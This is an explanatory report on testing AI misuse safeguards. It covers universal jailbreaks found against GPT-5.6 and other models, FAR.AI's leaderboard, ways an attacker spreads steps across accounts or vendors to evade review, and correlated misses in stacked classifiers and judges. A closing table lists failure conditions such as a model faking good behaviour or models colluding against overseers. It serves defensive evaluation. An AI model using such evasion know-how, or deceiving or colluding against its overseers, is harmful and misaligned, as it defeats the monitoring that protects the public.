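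*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) shows how wrong an estimate can be. In one example, experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who learns of the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they probably won't work. Only the third attack can then happen, so the attacker's knowledge of the ranking has made it wrong.

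In another of their examples, a defender has records of two kinds of attack but doesn't know that some attackers were highly skilled and others ordinary. This example applies directly to a company that reads its misuse logs.

| Attackers | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Everyone, as the defender sees it | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

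Attack B works better than attack A for both groups. It looks weaker in the bottom row only because ordinary attackers made nearly all the attempts at it. The defender concludes from that row that A is four times as dangerous and spends the budget on stopping it. When the new defence pushes the skilled attackers towards B, their success rate nearly doubles. An AI company can make the same mistake if amateurs account for most of the traffic on one of its products.

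Ezell and colleagues had defended the formula in 2010, arguing that expected consequences are a useful first indicator of terrorism risk and that estimating the probability of an attack is not fundamentally different from estimating that of an equipment failure. In a letter replying to Brown and Cox, Ezell and Collins objected that intelligence analysts already take account of what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't prove the alternative would work at full scale. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they don't have, and that a single counterexample can refute a general claim.

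Brown and Cox's counterexample is logically sound, but it doesn't show how often the formula misleads in practice. The complaint about scale also partly applies to AI, because a two-level calculation needs a complete list of paths and some idea of what the attacker wants. If a path is missing, the result is too optimistic. Comparing paths by pass rate and harm avoids guessing how likely an attack is, but it still requires estimates of both.

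Brown and Cox recommend hedging because an attacker may know things that the defender doesn't. In their example, an attacker chooses between two ports. An attack on port A has a 30% chance of success and one on port B a 60% chance. The defender can protect one port heavily, which saves 900,000 of the million people a successful attack there would otherwise kill, or both lightly, which saves 800,000 at either port. Protecting both is better if the attacker can find out beforehand whether an attack on B would work, and will switch to A if it wouldn't. It then saves 576,000 lives on average, while protecting only B, the seemingly obvious choice, saves 540,000.

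Threat estimates remain useful for casual users who don't adapt, since an operator can measure their share of the traffic.

### OpenAI's chain of steps

OpenAI's July 2026 safety document for GPT-5.6 contains a public example of this kind of mapping. The company says that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, and that it has barriers along the whole chain so that an attacker who completes one step will still fail to cause severe harm.

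The cybersecurity part covers fairly specific outcomes: an intrusion into industrial control systems, a flaw in widely used software that lets an attack spread by itself, and a theft or disruption costing billions in the international banking system. For biology, OpenAI considers two main paths, one where the model helps novices make and use a known threat and one where it helps experts. With outside experts, it split the work of acquiring or modifying a known respiratory virus into stages and tested its barriers against them. OpenAI keeps the details of its newer scenarios from the public because they could help an attacker. It has shared the scenarios with selected third parties, who are the only outsiders able to check whether a path is missing.

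The claim rests partly on OpenAI's argument that an attacker's effort would grow exponentially if every turn needed its own jailbreak. A serious cyberattack takes an agent dozens to hundreds of turns. Whether the effort grows that fast depends on how much the attacker has to redo after a failure. In a chain of ten steps, each with a 10% chance of getting through, an attacker who had to start over after every failure would need about ten billion starts on average. An attacker who could repeat only the failed step would need about 100 tries in total.

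Users banned while seeking biological advice keep the answers they already have, so an attacker's effort seems to grow only in proportion to the number of steps. OpenAI's barriers still cause delay and give its reviewers more chances to notice misuse. An agent's half-finished cyberattack may be harder to carry over to a new account, which makes it more plausible that effort grows exponentially with the number of steps in cybersecurity.

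A universal jailbreak undermines the argument in both cases, because the attacker no longer needs a new trick for each turn. Every path to harm then shares the same weakness, which is why OpenAI prioritizes blocking such jailbreaks. The UK's AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing so far, often within hours. Some let the model complete long tasks such as developing exploits. The testers had inside information that real attackers lack, and OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks they reported, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones. While such a jailbreak works, the checks inside the conversation amount to one barrier, however many turns the attack takes, and only the account reviews remain after it.

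The biology figures don't show whether an attacker could complete a whole chain of steps. When testers attempted six tasks based on OpenAI's newer scenarios, the barriers caught 93.5% of the key prompts. The missed prompts could all belong to one step, leaving the attacker stuck at the others, or they could be spread across every step, in which case a patient attacker could complete the chain. Evaluating the claim about chains therefore requires a result for each step and for the whole task.

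The chain also protects less if nobody sees all of it. OpenAI reviews accounts that reach certain risk thresholds, but if an attacker spreads twelve steps evenly over four accounts, each review covers only three, and three questions about laboratory work may look like a student's. When people use the models through another company's product, that company can attach an identifier for each user. This lets OpenAI act against one person instead of the whole business, but OpenAI can't connect a person's steps if the identifiers are missing or the person has several. Identity checks make extra accounts harder to set up, though OpenAI reserves them for its models' more sensitive abilities.

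Attackers who use several companies' models are even harder to counter, because at each step they can choose whichever capable model is easiest to get past. Suppose an attack has five steps and another company's model will help with four of them. OpenAI's barriers then affect only the remaining step. If the other model can do all five, OpenAI's barriers don't affect this attacker. However, switching to a weaker model leads to more mistakes, which the attacker may not be able to spot. Severe harm also requires money, equipment and skill, whichever model someone uses. OpenAI lists these among the obstacles for existing cyberattackers.

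Testers could find out which steps still depend on OpenAI's barriers by attempting the whole task twice, using several accounts and other companies' models both times but including GPT-5.6 in only one attempt. OpenAI's barriers determine the outcome at the steps testers can complete only with GPT-5.6.

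## How can thin coverage be found before an attacker finds it?

Once an operator knows which barriers every attacker has to pass, they need to find where those barriers are weak. An overall score is little help, because a barrier that stops 98% of attacks on average may stop hardly any in one language or through one product. The six tests below check for such gaps, in an order that avoids wasted work. For example, the results of an attack on the whole stack are hard to interpret if one of the barriers was off.

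| Test | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check that each barrier is running as configured | A barrier that is off, out of date or set to the wrong threshold | A barrier that runs correctly but is weak |
| 2. Attack each barrier with the others off | A weak barrier behind a strong one | Faults in how barriers hand cases to each other |
| 3. Attack the whole stack | How often an attack gets all the way through | Which barrier did the work |
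| 4. Withhold whole families of attack from development | Whether a barrier works on attacks unlike those it was built on | Families nobody has invented yet |
| 5. Vary the language, file type, conversation length, tools and model version | Places where coverage is thin or missing | Weaknesses that need an untried combination |
| 6. Record effort as well as success | How hard a weakness was to find | How hard it would be for someone with other skills or access |

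### Is the barrier running?

Skipping a configuration check can spoil an expensive test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak against the cybersecurity barriers of GPT-5.5, the predecessor of GPT-5.6. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI then updated the barriers several times, but that a configuration fault in the deployed version kept AISI from checking whether the final barriers worked. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the same account and adds that the jailbreak had worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied.

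A product can also be less safe than its published scores suggest even when it runs as the company intended. In Cisco's tests with long conversations, attacks on xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded about twice as often with its reasoning mode off as with it on. The mode is off by default, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), and the researchers found no public benchmark or model card that mentions this kind of difference.

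Makers of antivirus software can check that a program is on by using a harmless test file that their products all treat as a virus. An AI operator can similarly set every barrier to block a harmless phrase, then send that phrase through every app, partner product and programming interface that leads to the model. Random spot checks are not enough because they can miss a route. If a route with no classifier carries 2% of the traffic, there is a 13% chance that none of 100 randomly chosen requests will use it, while an attacker who finds it can send every request through it. The test phrase checks only whether a barrier is on, so to check the threshold, the operator can also resend a few hundred stored requests and see whether their scores or the decisions have changed since the last update.

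### One barrier at a time, then the whole stack

A strong barrier can hide a weak one. Suppose an input classifier stops 99% of attacks and an output classifier behind it stops only half. Of 1,000 attacks, ten get past the first and five get past both, so the operator sees an attack success rate of 0.5% and may believe the product has two good barriers. If the operator turned off the input classifier, 500 of the 1,000 would get through. Roughly the same would happen once an attacker found a reliable way past the input classifier.

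Outside testers can run this kind of test only if the developer helps. In an earlier collaboration on biological misuse, OpenAI let AISI switch off selected barriers and account enforcement so that it could test individual components. OpenAI also gave AISI versions of its models with some guardrails removed.

Results for single components also show how much each one contributes, which an operator can't learn from the overall figures alone. On OpenAI's deliberately hard cybersecurity cases, its monitoring system caught 74.9% from the prompts, 79.8% from the answers and 80.6% overall, so checking the prompts as well as the answers added less than one percentage point. In biology it added about five, raising the share caught from 89.7% to 94.8%.

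The most useful measure of the whole stack is how much harmful work an attacker can finish. OpenAI used CyberGym, a public set of cybersecurity tasks that can take an agent hundreds of steps. Without barriers, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.6% of the tasks normally and 83.0% under the best universal jailbreak from OpenAI's automated search, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With the barriers on, the model solved 10% under the same jailbreak. OpenAI then strengthened the barriers, and the rate fell to 0%. The repair therefore worked against the attack that prompted it, but this result is little evidence of how the barriers would handle the next attack.

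### FAR.AI's leaderboard

A tester with no inside help can still attack complete stacks and compare them. Timm, Struppek and colleagues did this for the nonprofit FAR.AI in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). They collected 67 techniques, mostly adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums, and wrote software to combine them. There are more than 100 million valid combinations. The team drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced tester put together another 500 by hand.

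The harmful requests covered five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. With 72 requests in each area, trying every attack on every request would have taken 540,000 conversations per model. The team first tried each attack on eight requests per area, which took 60,000 conversations. Attacks that worked on at least half were tested on 24 new requests, and those that again worked on at least half were tested on all 72. The team counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on at least three quarters of the requests in at least one area.

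| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

That makes 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gap between the two pairs of models is too large for details of the method to explain, but the individual figures should be read with caution.

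FAR.AI puts the cost of breaking the last two models at more than $14,200. This is a statistical lower bound, not the amount the team spent. If a universal jailbreak exists among the combinations, the researchers are 95% confident that an attacker searching in the same way would have to spend at least that much to find it. They give the same $14,200 bound for biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the search also found no universal jailbreak. The bound therefore depends more on how far FAR.AI searched than on how strong a particular model is.

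The low prices depend on the definition too. The average is the total money spent divided by the number of jailbreaks found, including many variations on one idea. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, gives a price of $24 for cyberattacks on Grok 4.5, apparently calculated this way. Timm and colleagues estimate $206 for an attacker who needs one jailbreak and wants to be sure it is reliable. A serious attacker could easily afford either. The announcement also says that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every area, but the full report records no universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 in biology.

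Grading errors may partly explain that gap in biology. An automatic grader decided which answers were harmful, and a human check of 600 of its decisions found that it had missed 23.6% of the true jailbreaks overall and 33% of those in biology. At that rate, even a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score only about 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. Grading errors can't explain the whole gap, since ten biology jailbreaks did reach the threshold on the older Grok 4.3. The 33% estimate is also based on only 60 cases. Still, an operator who relied on that zero would be taking a risk. Grading errors are a less likely explanation for OpenAI's clean results, because a check of 100 answers from GPT-5.5 found no missed jailbreaks.

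The expert's attacks were far more likely to work than the random ones (77% against 6% on Grok 4.5). But the ten combinations of weak model and area ranked in nearly the same order of vulnerability under both methods, with a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 means identical order. A defender with a small budget can therefore use a cheap random search to decide where to send the experts. However, both methods used the same 67 techniques, so both would miss weaknesses that only other techniques would expose.

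FAR.AI turned the same techniques into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Version 1.0 requires barriers that stop any known or easily found version of these jailbreaks from reliably producing usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Developers can meet it using defences that others have already described publicly and deployed, so a model that fails is vulnerable to attacks that its competitors stop. A buyer or regulator can act on that result. The standard is a low bar, and FAR.AI warns that passing doesn't certify a model as secure.

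### A clean score and a jailbreak within hours

FAR.AI tested Sol in the week of 13 July 2026 and found nothing. A few days earlier, OpenAI had reported that AISI's experts found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. Those jailbreaks appeared to leave Sol's hacking ability intact. AISI had listed no report of its own on Sol's barriers by late October, so the public evidence is OpenAI's description, though the company had little reason to exaggerate its own failures.

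The testers worked under very different conditions.

| Testers | What they could see | How they searched | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | The model's answers | 1,500 fixed attacks | No universal jailbreak |
| OpenAI's automated search | Not stated | Over 700,000 GPU-hours | Best attack solved 10% of tasks, and 0% after fixes |
| Four private teams | Answers, classifier labels and the monitor's reasoning | Experts and automated tools, for more than a month | Unspecified findings, which OpenAI says it fixed before launch |
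| AISI | All of that, plus the exact wording of the policy | Several rounds of expert attacks | Universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round |

FAR.AI's attacks were static, while AISI's experts could adapt and see hidden information about which barrier flagged an attack and why. Comparing the two therefore can't separate the effect of adapting from the effects of skill and inside knowledge. OpenAI could measure the effect of the hidden information by giving two equally skilled teams the same number of hours and showing it to only one. If both succeeded about equally fast, ordinary attackers would be a more urgent worry than AISI's results alone suggest.

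Before FAR.AI began testing, OpenAI had also worked to fix the specific jailbreaks AISI reported, so the two teams didn't attack exactly the same system. The same uncertainty affects GPT-5.5, which FAR.AI tested about two months after AISI had broken it in six hours. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak. OpenAI's repairs may have worked, or FAR.AI's fixed attacks may never have been able to find the vulnerability. AISI's check of the final version might have settled this, but the configuration fault prevented it.

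Even among the techniques on FAR.AI's own list, a clean result can miss many jailbreaks. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 of all the combinations would. With 100 million combinations, that could still leave up to about 300,000 jailbreaks. FAR.AI also left out every method that searches by adapting to the target, because running such searches across so many attacks and requests would have cost too much. One omitted method is an automated attack that AISI published in February 2026. AISI says it generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

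A larger search helps only if it covers the right places. OpenAI's automated search would have taken about 80 years on a single A100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. AISI's people, with their inside access, still found universal jailbreaks that OpenAI had to fix. A developer's claim of "no jailbreaks found" therefore means little unless the developer also states who searched, for how long, with what access, and whether they could adapt their attacks.

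OpenAI has since released stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It describes Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than Sol, including over longer tasks. This is OpenAI's own assessment, and the same questions about the search apply to it.

### Attacks the developers haven't seen

Developers use known jailbreaks to train classifiers and set thresholds, and they fix whatever testers report. If they then test the barrier on new examples of the same kinds of attack, a high score may mean only that it detects those kinds. The fourth test avoids this by sorting known attacks into families by their basic method and setting some families aside before development begins.

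Suppose a classifier catches 97% of new examples from eight attack families used in training, but 55% from two families the developers never used. The 55% figure is a better guide to how the classifier will do against a new kind of attack. Withholding individual prompts instead of whole families would not have revealed the gap, because similar prompts would still have been in the training data. Similarly, FAR.AI rewrote the prompts it found in public because developers tend to block the exact wording that circulates, while the idea behind it may still work.

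An attack family stops being useful for finding thin coverage once someone has used it to improve the barrier. The operator then needs a new one, and outside testers are a good source because the developers can't have trained on attacks they haven't received. This is one reason to have outsiders test the barrier before they share their findings with the developers.

Withholding known attacks from training leaves a barrier weaker than it could be, so a developer can measure the barrier with some attack families withheld and then train the released version on all of them. The score won't describe the released version exactly, but it is probably a fair estimate of how well that version handles attacks neither version has seen. The estimate will be too optimistic if the withheld families differ little from the others except in name, so someone who didn't build the barrier should sort the attacks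 into families.

### Languages, files, long conversations and older models

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8*, criticise safety testing as fragmented, with separate tests for text and images. An attacker can combine any types of input the product accepts. Timm and colleagues recommend that test suites cover several languages, encoded text, images, long conversations, planted instructions and tools. Their leaderboard covers only part of this, because they sent each attack as one message with at most a scripted follow-up, and gave the models no tools.

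The number of combinations grows quickly but can remain manageable. Twenty languages, five file types, three conversation lengths, four sets of tools and three model versions make 3,600 combinations. Trying eight harmful requests in each takes 28,800 conversations, fewer than half as many as FAR.AI's first round for one model. The operator can then examine the worst combinations closely. This screen will miss some weaknesses. FAR.AI's rule drops any attack that succeeds on fewer than four of the eight requests, so an attack that works on 40% of requests has about a 59% chance of being dropped.

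Each combination also needs some harmless requests, because otherwise a classifier that blocked everything written in Swahili would look perfect in Swahili. The operator should also test combinations that few customers use, because developers will have seen the fewest examples of these and attackers can still use them.

Conversation length alone can change which product looks safest. In Cisco's tests, attacks on Google's Gemini 3 Pro succeeded about 18% of the time with single prompts and 73% in longer conversations. For more than half of the 15 models, the two success rates differed by at least 15 percentage points, in one direction or the other.

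Tools expose a model to attackers who plant instructions, and a model that does badly against malicious users may do well against these attackers. In December 2026, Gray Swan (2026), a security company, launched a public tracker with 17 safety benchmarks. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the best result, with planted instructions taking it over 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, compared with 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia. The older Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the two weak models on FAR.AI's leaderboard. Google may have improved its barriers between the two models, but the two tests also measure different things, so a good score on one can't replace running the other.

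Testers should test older versions of a model separately for as long as anyone can use them. FAR.AI's expert attacks included ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but in the other four areas Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more. Operators sometimes direct users to a weaker model themselves. When Sol blocks a request, for example, OpenAI offers the user a retry on a less capable model. Testers should accept that offer and check what the second model reveals.

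### How long did it take?

If testers record only whether they broke a barrier, and not how much work it took, a barrier that took ten minutes to break gets the same mark as one that took a week. The developer then can't see improvement until the testers fail completely. That may never happen, since AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested.

The institute therefore measures how long an expert needs to find one. Its December 2025 trends report compared two leading models released six months apart and found that the second took about 40 times as long to break for biological misuse. The UK government says the time rose from minutes to several hours.

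The improvement is real, but it concerns only two models and one kind of harm. AISI reports rising times only for certain models and categories of harmful request, so the hours needed to break barriers in biology shouldn't reassure anyone about fraud or cyberattacks. Several hours is little time for an expert, although an ordinary attacker without AISI's skills or inside access would probably need much longer. The time can also fall again. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing barriers with OpenAI and Anthropic, Davies emphasises that attacks grow more sophisticated as defences improve.

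A single search gives a poor estimate of how long success takes, because luck matters. If successes arrive at random after six hours on average, one search in ten will succeed within about 38 minutes. Several people should therefore search separately and record even the searches that find nothing. If a team searches for 100 hours without success, the same assumption of randomness implies that its average with those methods is unlikely to be below about 33 hours, though a more skilled team could still be much faster.

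The record should also state how much the testers spent on computing and how many attempts they made, because account bans limit how many attempts a real attacker gets. Developers don't yet report these things in a common form. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* points out that there is no agreed way to compare barriers across models. The Frontier Model Forum has drafted a rating for individual jailbreaks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the rating scores how easy each jailbreak is to discover and how much damage it could do.

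## Do several barriers together hold better than one?

An operator who finds a weak barrier can repair it or put another one behind it. The usual argument for adding another is that the miss rates of independent barriers multiply. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If all ten always fail in the same cases, the combined failure rate is still 10%, and nine of them add no protection. Real combinations of barriers fall between these extremes, and researchers have measured very few of them.

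### Correcting the multiplication

For two barriers, the corrected formula is:

joint miss rate = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of attacks that each barrier misses on its own, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0 means that a miss by one barrier doesn't change the probability that the other will miss too. If both barriers miss exactly the same attacks, the correlation is 1.

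Suppose two barriers each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. With a correlation of 0.43 between their misses, that rate rises by 0.43 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 3.9 percentage points, to 4.9%.

| Correlation | Attacks that get past both barriers | Share of one barrier's misses that the other stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.43 | 4.9% | 51% |
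| 0.7 | 7.3% | 27% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0% |

As the last column shows, a positive correlation reduces the value of a second barrier but doesn't remove it. At a correlation of 0.43, a second barrier that stops 90% of all attacks stops only about half of those that got past the first, because those attacks are harder to catch than average. Adding it still cuts the number of successful attacks by about half.

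When one barrier is much stronger than the other, a correlation that looks modest can mean complete overlap. If one misses 1% of attacks and the other 10%, the correlation can't be higher than about 0.30. At that value, every attack that gets past the strong barrier also gets past the weak one, so the weak one stops no additional attacks.

### Why barriers miss the same attacks

Safety engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables several devices at once, such as a flood that reaches both backup pumps. They often measure this risk with the beta factor, the share of a device's failures that come from such events. Suppose two valves each fail once in 100 uses, and 10% of those failures have a common cause. Both valves then fail together about once in 925 uses, instead of once in 10,000 if their failures were independent. A third valve of the same kind would only improve this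 to about once in 1,000, because the common cause would disable it too.

AI barriers can also fail from a common cause. Two classifiers may have learned from the same artificial examples, two judges may run on the same underlying model, or one settings file may switch off two barriers. Barriers may also share a blind spot. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) gives an example, with invented rates, in which a stranger plants instructions in a document that an assistant retrieves. The input classifier reads only the user's message, so adding it lowers the attack's success rate from 80% to just 76%.

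Barriers with nothing in common can still miss the same attacks, because some attacks are harder to catch than others. Suppose a fifth of all attacks are hard, and two unrelated barriers each miss half of the hard attacks and none of the easy ones. Each barrier then misses 10% of all attacks. Multiplying the two rates suggests that 1% of attacks get past both barriers, but a quarter of the hard attacks do, which is 5% of all attacks. The correlation between the two barriers' misses is 0.44. Eckhardt and Lee proved in 1985 that differences in difficulty are enough to make independently written programs fail together. A year later, Knight and Leveson tested such programs and found that they did not fail independently.

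The remedy depends on why the barriers fail together. Moving one judge to a different model may remove a common cause, but it won't make a hard attack easier to catch. An adaptive attacker will also learn which attacks are hard to catch and send only those. In the example, this raises the success rate against both barriers from 5% to 25%.

### How many layers is a stack worth?

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, expresses the overlap as a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers":

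equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

In this formula, g is the geometric mean of the barriers' miss rates, which for two barriers is √(p₁ × p₂). The result is the number of independent barriers, each with miss rate g, that would let the same share of attacks through. Two barriers that each miss 10% of attacks and jointly miss 4.9% are equivalent to ln(0.049) / ln(0.1), or about 1.3, independent barriers. If their misses were independent, the result would be 2.

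Complete overlap gives a value of 1 only when the barriers are equally strong. In general, the lowest possible value, or floor, is:

floor = ln(lowest single miss rate) / ln(g)

If one barrier misses 50% of attacks and the other misses 5%, the floor is about 1.6. A stack of these two that scored 1.7 would let through 4.3% of attacks, only slightly less than the 5% that the better barrier lets through alone, even though the score looks respectable. Judging a score therefore requires comparing it with both its floor and the number of barriers in the stack.

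The score also doesn't measure how many attacks a stack stops. Two independent barriers that each miss 90% of attacks count as two full layers, but 81% of attacks still get past both.

### Rules and judges on 1,119 agent actions

Yang used this measure to compare two kinds of action gate. The first was a set of 174 fixed rules, each matching a text pattern in an agent's proposed action. The second was an AI judge, and Yang tried four: GPT-5.5 and three Claude models of different sizes. Yang tested all five gates on the same 1,119 labelled actions, of which 560 were dangerous enough to block.

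The rules missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions and one of the judges missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Two judges that each missed 10.5% still missed 5.2% together, almost five times the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent.

A request for human review counts as a catch in these figures but not in the table, where only outright blocks count.

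| Stack | Dangerous actions missed by every member, of 560 | Equivalent layers | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges (six pairs) | 27 to 53 | 1.2 to 1.4 | 1.02 to 1.17 |
| Three Claude judges | 32 | 1.5 | 1.13 |
| All four judges | 19 | 1.7 | 1.13 |
| Rules and one judge (four pairs) | 7 to 14 | 1.9 to 2.1 | 1.01 to 1.09 |
| Rules and all four judges | 2 | 2.8 | 1.14 |

All four judges together missed more dangerous actions than the rules combined with any single judge. The median correlation was 0.43 between two judges and 0.01 between the rules and a judge. Choosing judges from different companies made little difference. When Yang added a judge from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, pairing it with any of the other four was worth only 1.3 layers. The 2.8 in the last row of the table is based on two missed actions, so it is very uncertain.

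Yang estimated how much of the judges' overlap came from some actions being harder to judge than others. The estimates ranged from 32% to 62% depending on the method, so the data aren't enough to determine the share. The stack of judges misses the same number of actions whatever the share is.

The rules did far worse on unfamiliar material. They missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions (46 of 87) in one of the three collections, which covered areas the rules weren't written for, such as cloud accounts and databases. They missed about 6% in each of the other two, but those were easier tests because developers had tuned the rules on one and added new rules when the other exposed gaps. Yang also created the software that contains the rules.

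The rules and every judge did worse on a test of 558 risky pieces of code from another research team, each missing more than half. On a scale where 0 is complete overlap and 1 is independence, the rules paired with a judge scored between 0.43 and 0.49, while two judges scored between 0.11 and 0.19. Combining rules with a judge therefore still worked better than combining judges, but the rules no longer looked nearly independent of the judges. Even on the main data, Yang could report only that there was no detected correlation between the rules and the judges, and a formal test for independence failed.

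No attacker adapted to any barrier in this study. Someone who knows the rules can word a dangerous action so that no pattern matches it, and the stack then misses whatever the judge misses. In the example above, that would raise the joint miss rate from 1.3% to 10.5%, even before the attacker tries to fool the judge. Yang warns that a score near 2 is no protection against someone who looks for actions that both barriers miss.

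### Seven barriers against an adaptive attack

In *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble*, Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues (August 2026) tested seven barriers against an attack that does adapt. They put the barriers around Vicuna-7B, a small model with weak safety training that anyone can download, and repeated the work on another such model, Llama-2-7b-chat. The barriers were two filters for strange-looking text, two activation probes, a classifier, an added instruction reminding the model to refuse, and a method that alters the prompt in several ways and returns an answer typical of the majority. An automatic search attacked each barrier with 100 harmful requests, in three independent runs.

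The researchers distinguish three questions that people often confuse: whether separate attacks on two barriers succeed for the same requests, whether both barriers miss the same prompt, and how often an attack on the complete stack succeeds.

For the same requests, no pair's correlation was distinguishable from that of a control, in which the researchers repeated the attack on Vicuna with no barrier. The results of two such runs had an average correlation of 0.62, because some requests are easier to get answered than others and the attack kept succeeding on those. Among the fifteen pairs that didn't include the classifier, correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. The highest pair exceeded the control by only 0.026, while the control itself varied by 0.094 between runs.

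The experiment found no sign that similar barriers share weaknesses beyond what the requests and the attack explain, but this doesn't mean that the barriers were independent. The researchers estimated in two ways how much of the correlation came from differences between requests, and got 71% and 83%. An earlier version of the paper lacked this control and presented correlations of 0.30 to 0.75 as evidence that the barriers depended on one another. Yang compares the judges' results with those older figures, so the agreement between the two studies is weaker support than it seems.

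To see whether barriers miss the same prompts, the researchers sent 800 attack prompts to all seven barriers. Four changed almost nothing, each returning the unprotected model's own answer at least 770 times. Two of those four blocked no prompts, so their misses had a correlation of 1. A tester who hadn't also sent the prompts to the unprotected model might have concluded that these two barriers shared a weakness, when neither was doing anything.

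One of the ineffective barriers was a probe that looked excellent in an ordinary test. Its AUROC was 0.93, meaning a randomly chosen harmful prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 93% of the time. At its working threshold, the probe blocked 89 of 100 harmful requests in their plain form, but none of 300 once the attack had adapted.

The classifier was the only barrier that made a large difference. The search succeeded 74% of the time with no barrier and 3% of the time against the classifier. The researchers then tried a different attack, in which a language model reads each reply and rewrites its prompt. This attack tried only about 24 prompts per request, compared with 720 for the search, but the classifier barely reduced its success rate, from 22% to 19%. The comparison isn't exact, because attacks on a barrier started from prompts that had been refined on the unprotected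 model.

Finally, the researchers attacked complete stacks. The predictions in the table count the requests on which every barrier had failed in the separate tests.

| Stack on Vicuna | Attack success, predicted | Attack success, measured | Against the best single barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven barriers | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six barriers, without the classifier | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| The two text filters | 65% | 72% | 72% |

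The six-barrier stack did better than its best member, but by less than half as much as predicted. Alotaibi and colleagues attribute the gap to barriers interfering with one another. Chance probably explains part of it, because the prediction counts a request as safe if even one of the separate searches happened to fail. The two text filters blocked only 7 of the 800 shared prompts between them, so they could hardly have interfered with each other, yet the prediction for that pair was still seven points too low.

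Interference between barriers is a more convincing explanation for the false blocks. The unprotected model refused 8 of 100 harmless prompts. When the researchers added the barriers one at a time, the two text filters caused no further refusals, but each of the other five did. Across those separate tests, 60 different prompts were refused. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that had not been refused in any separate test. Some of the barriers change the prompt or the model's instructions, so the rest of the stack receives altered text.

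The classifier alone refused 26 of the harmless prompts and let 3% of attacks through. With six more barriers, refusals of harmless prompts more than tripled, while attack success was about 2%, too close to 3% for the experiment to detect a difference. Against this attack, an operator would have done better to install only the classifier, though that may not hold against the other attack.

These results are only weak direct evidence about today's commercial stacks. Both target models date from 2023 and are tiny by current standards, every attack was a single message, and a program did most of the grading. On Llama 2, the search succeeded on only about 15% of requests without any barrier, and the correlation between control runs varied from 0.17 to 0.50, too unstable for comparison. Developers can measure correlations well only for barriers that fail fairly often, so those with strong barriers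 will struggle to measure them.

### Seven training techniques with shared weaknesses

Dung and Mai looked for shared failures by reasoning instead of experiment. Their October 2025 analysis covers seven alignment techniques, which are ways of building or training a model so that it behaves as people intend. For each one, they asked whether seven conditions could make it fail:

- Developers won't accept the extra cost or weaker performance.
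- Abilities grow very large or jump suddenly.
- The model learns early on to fake good behaviour.
- Several models work together against their overseers.
- Narrow training, for example on insecure code, makes the model misbehave in general.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

| Technique | How it is supposed to work | Conditions that could defeat it |
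|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate answers, and training rewards the ones they prefer | 5 |
| AI feedback | Another model rates the answers according to written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
| Debate | Two models argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Developers adjust internal signals linked to traits such as honesty | 2 |
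| Scientist AI | The model explains and predicts but pursues no goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
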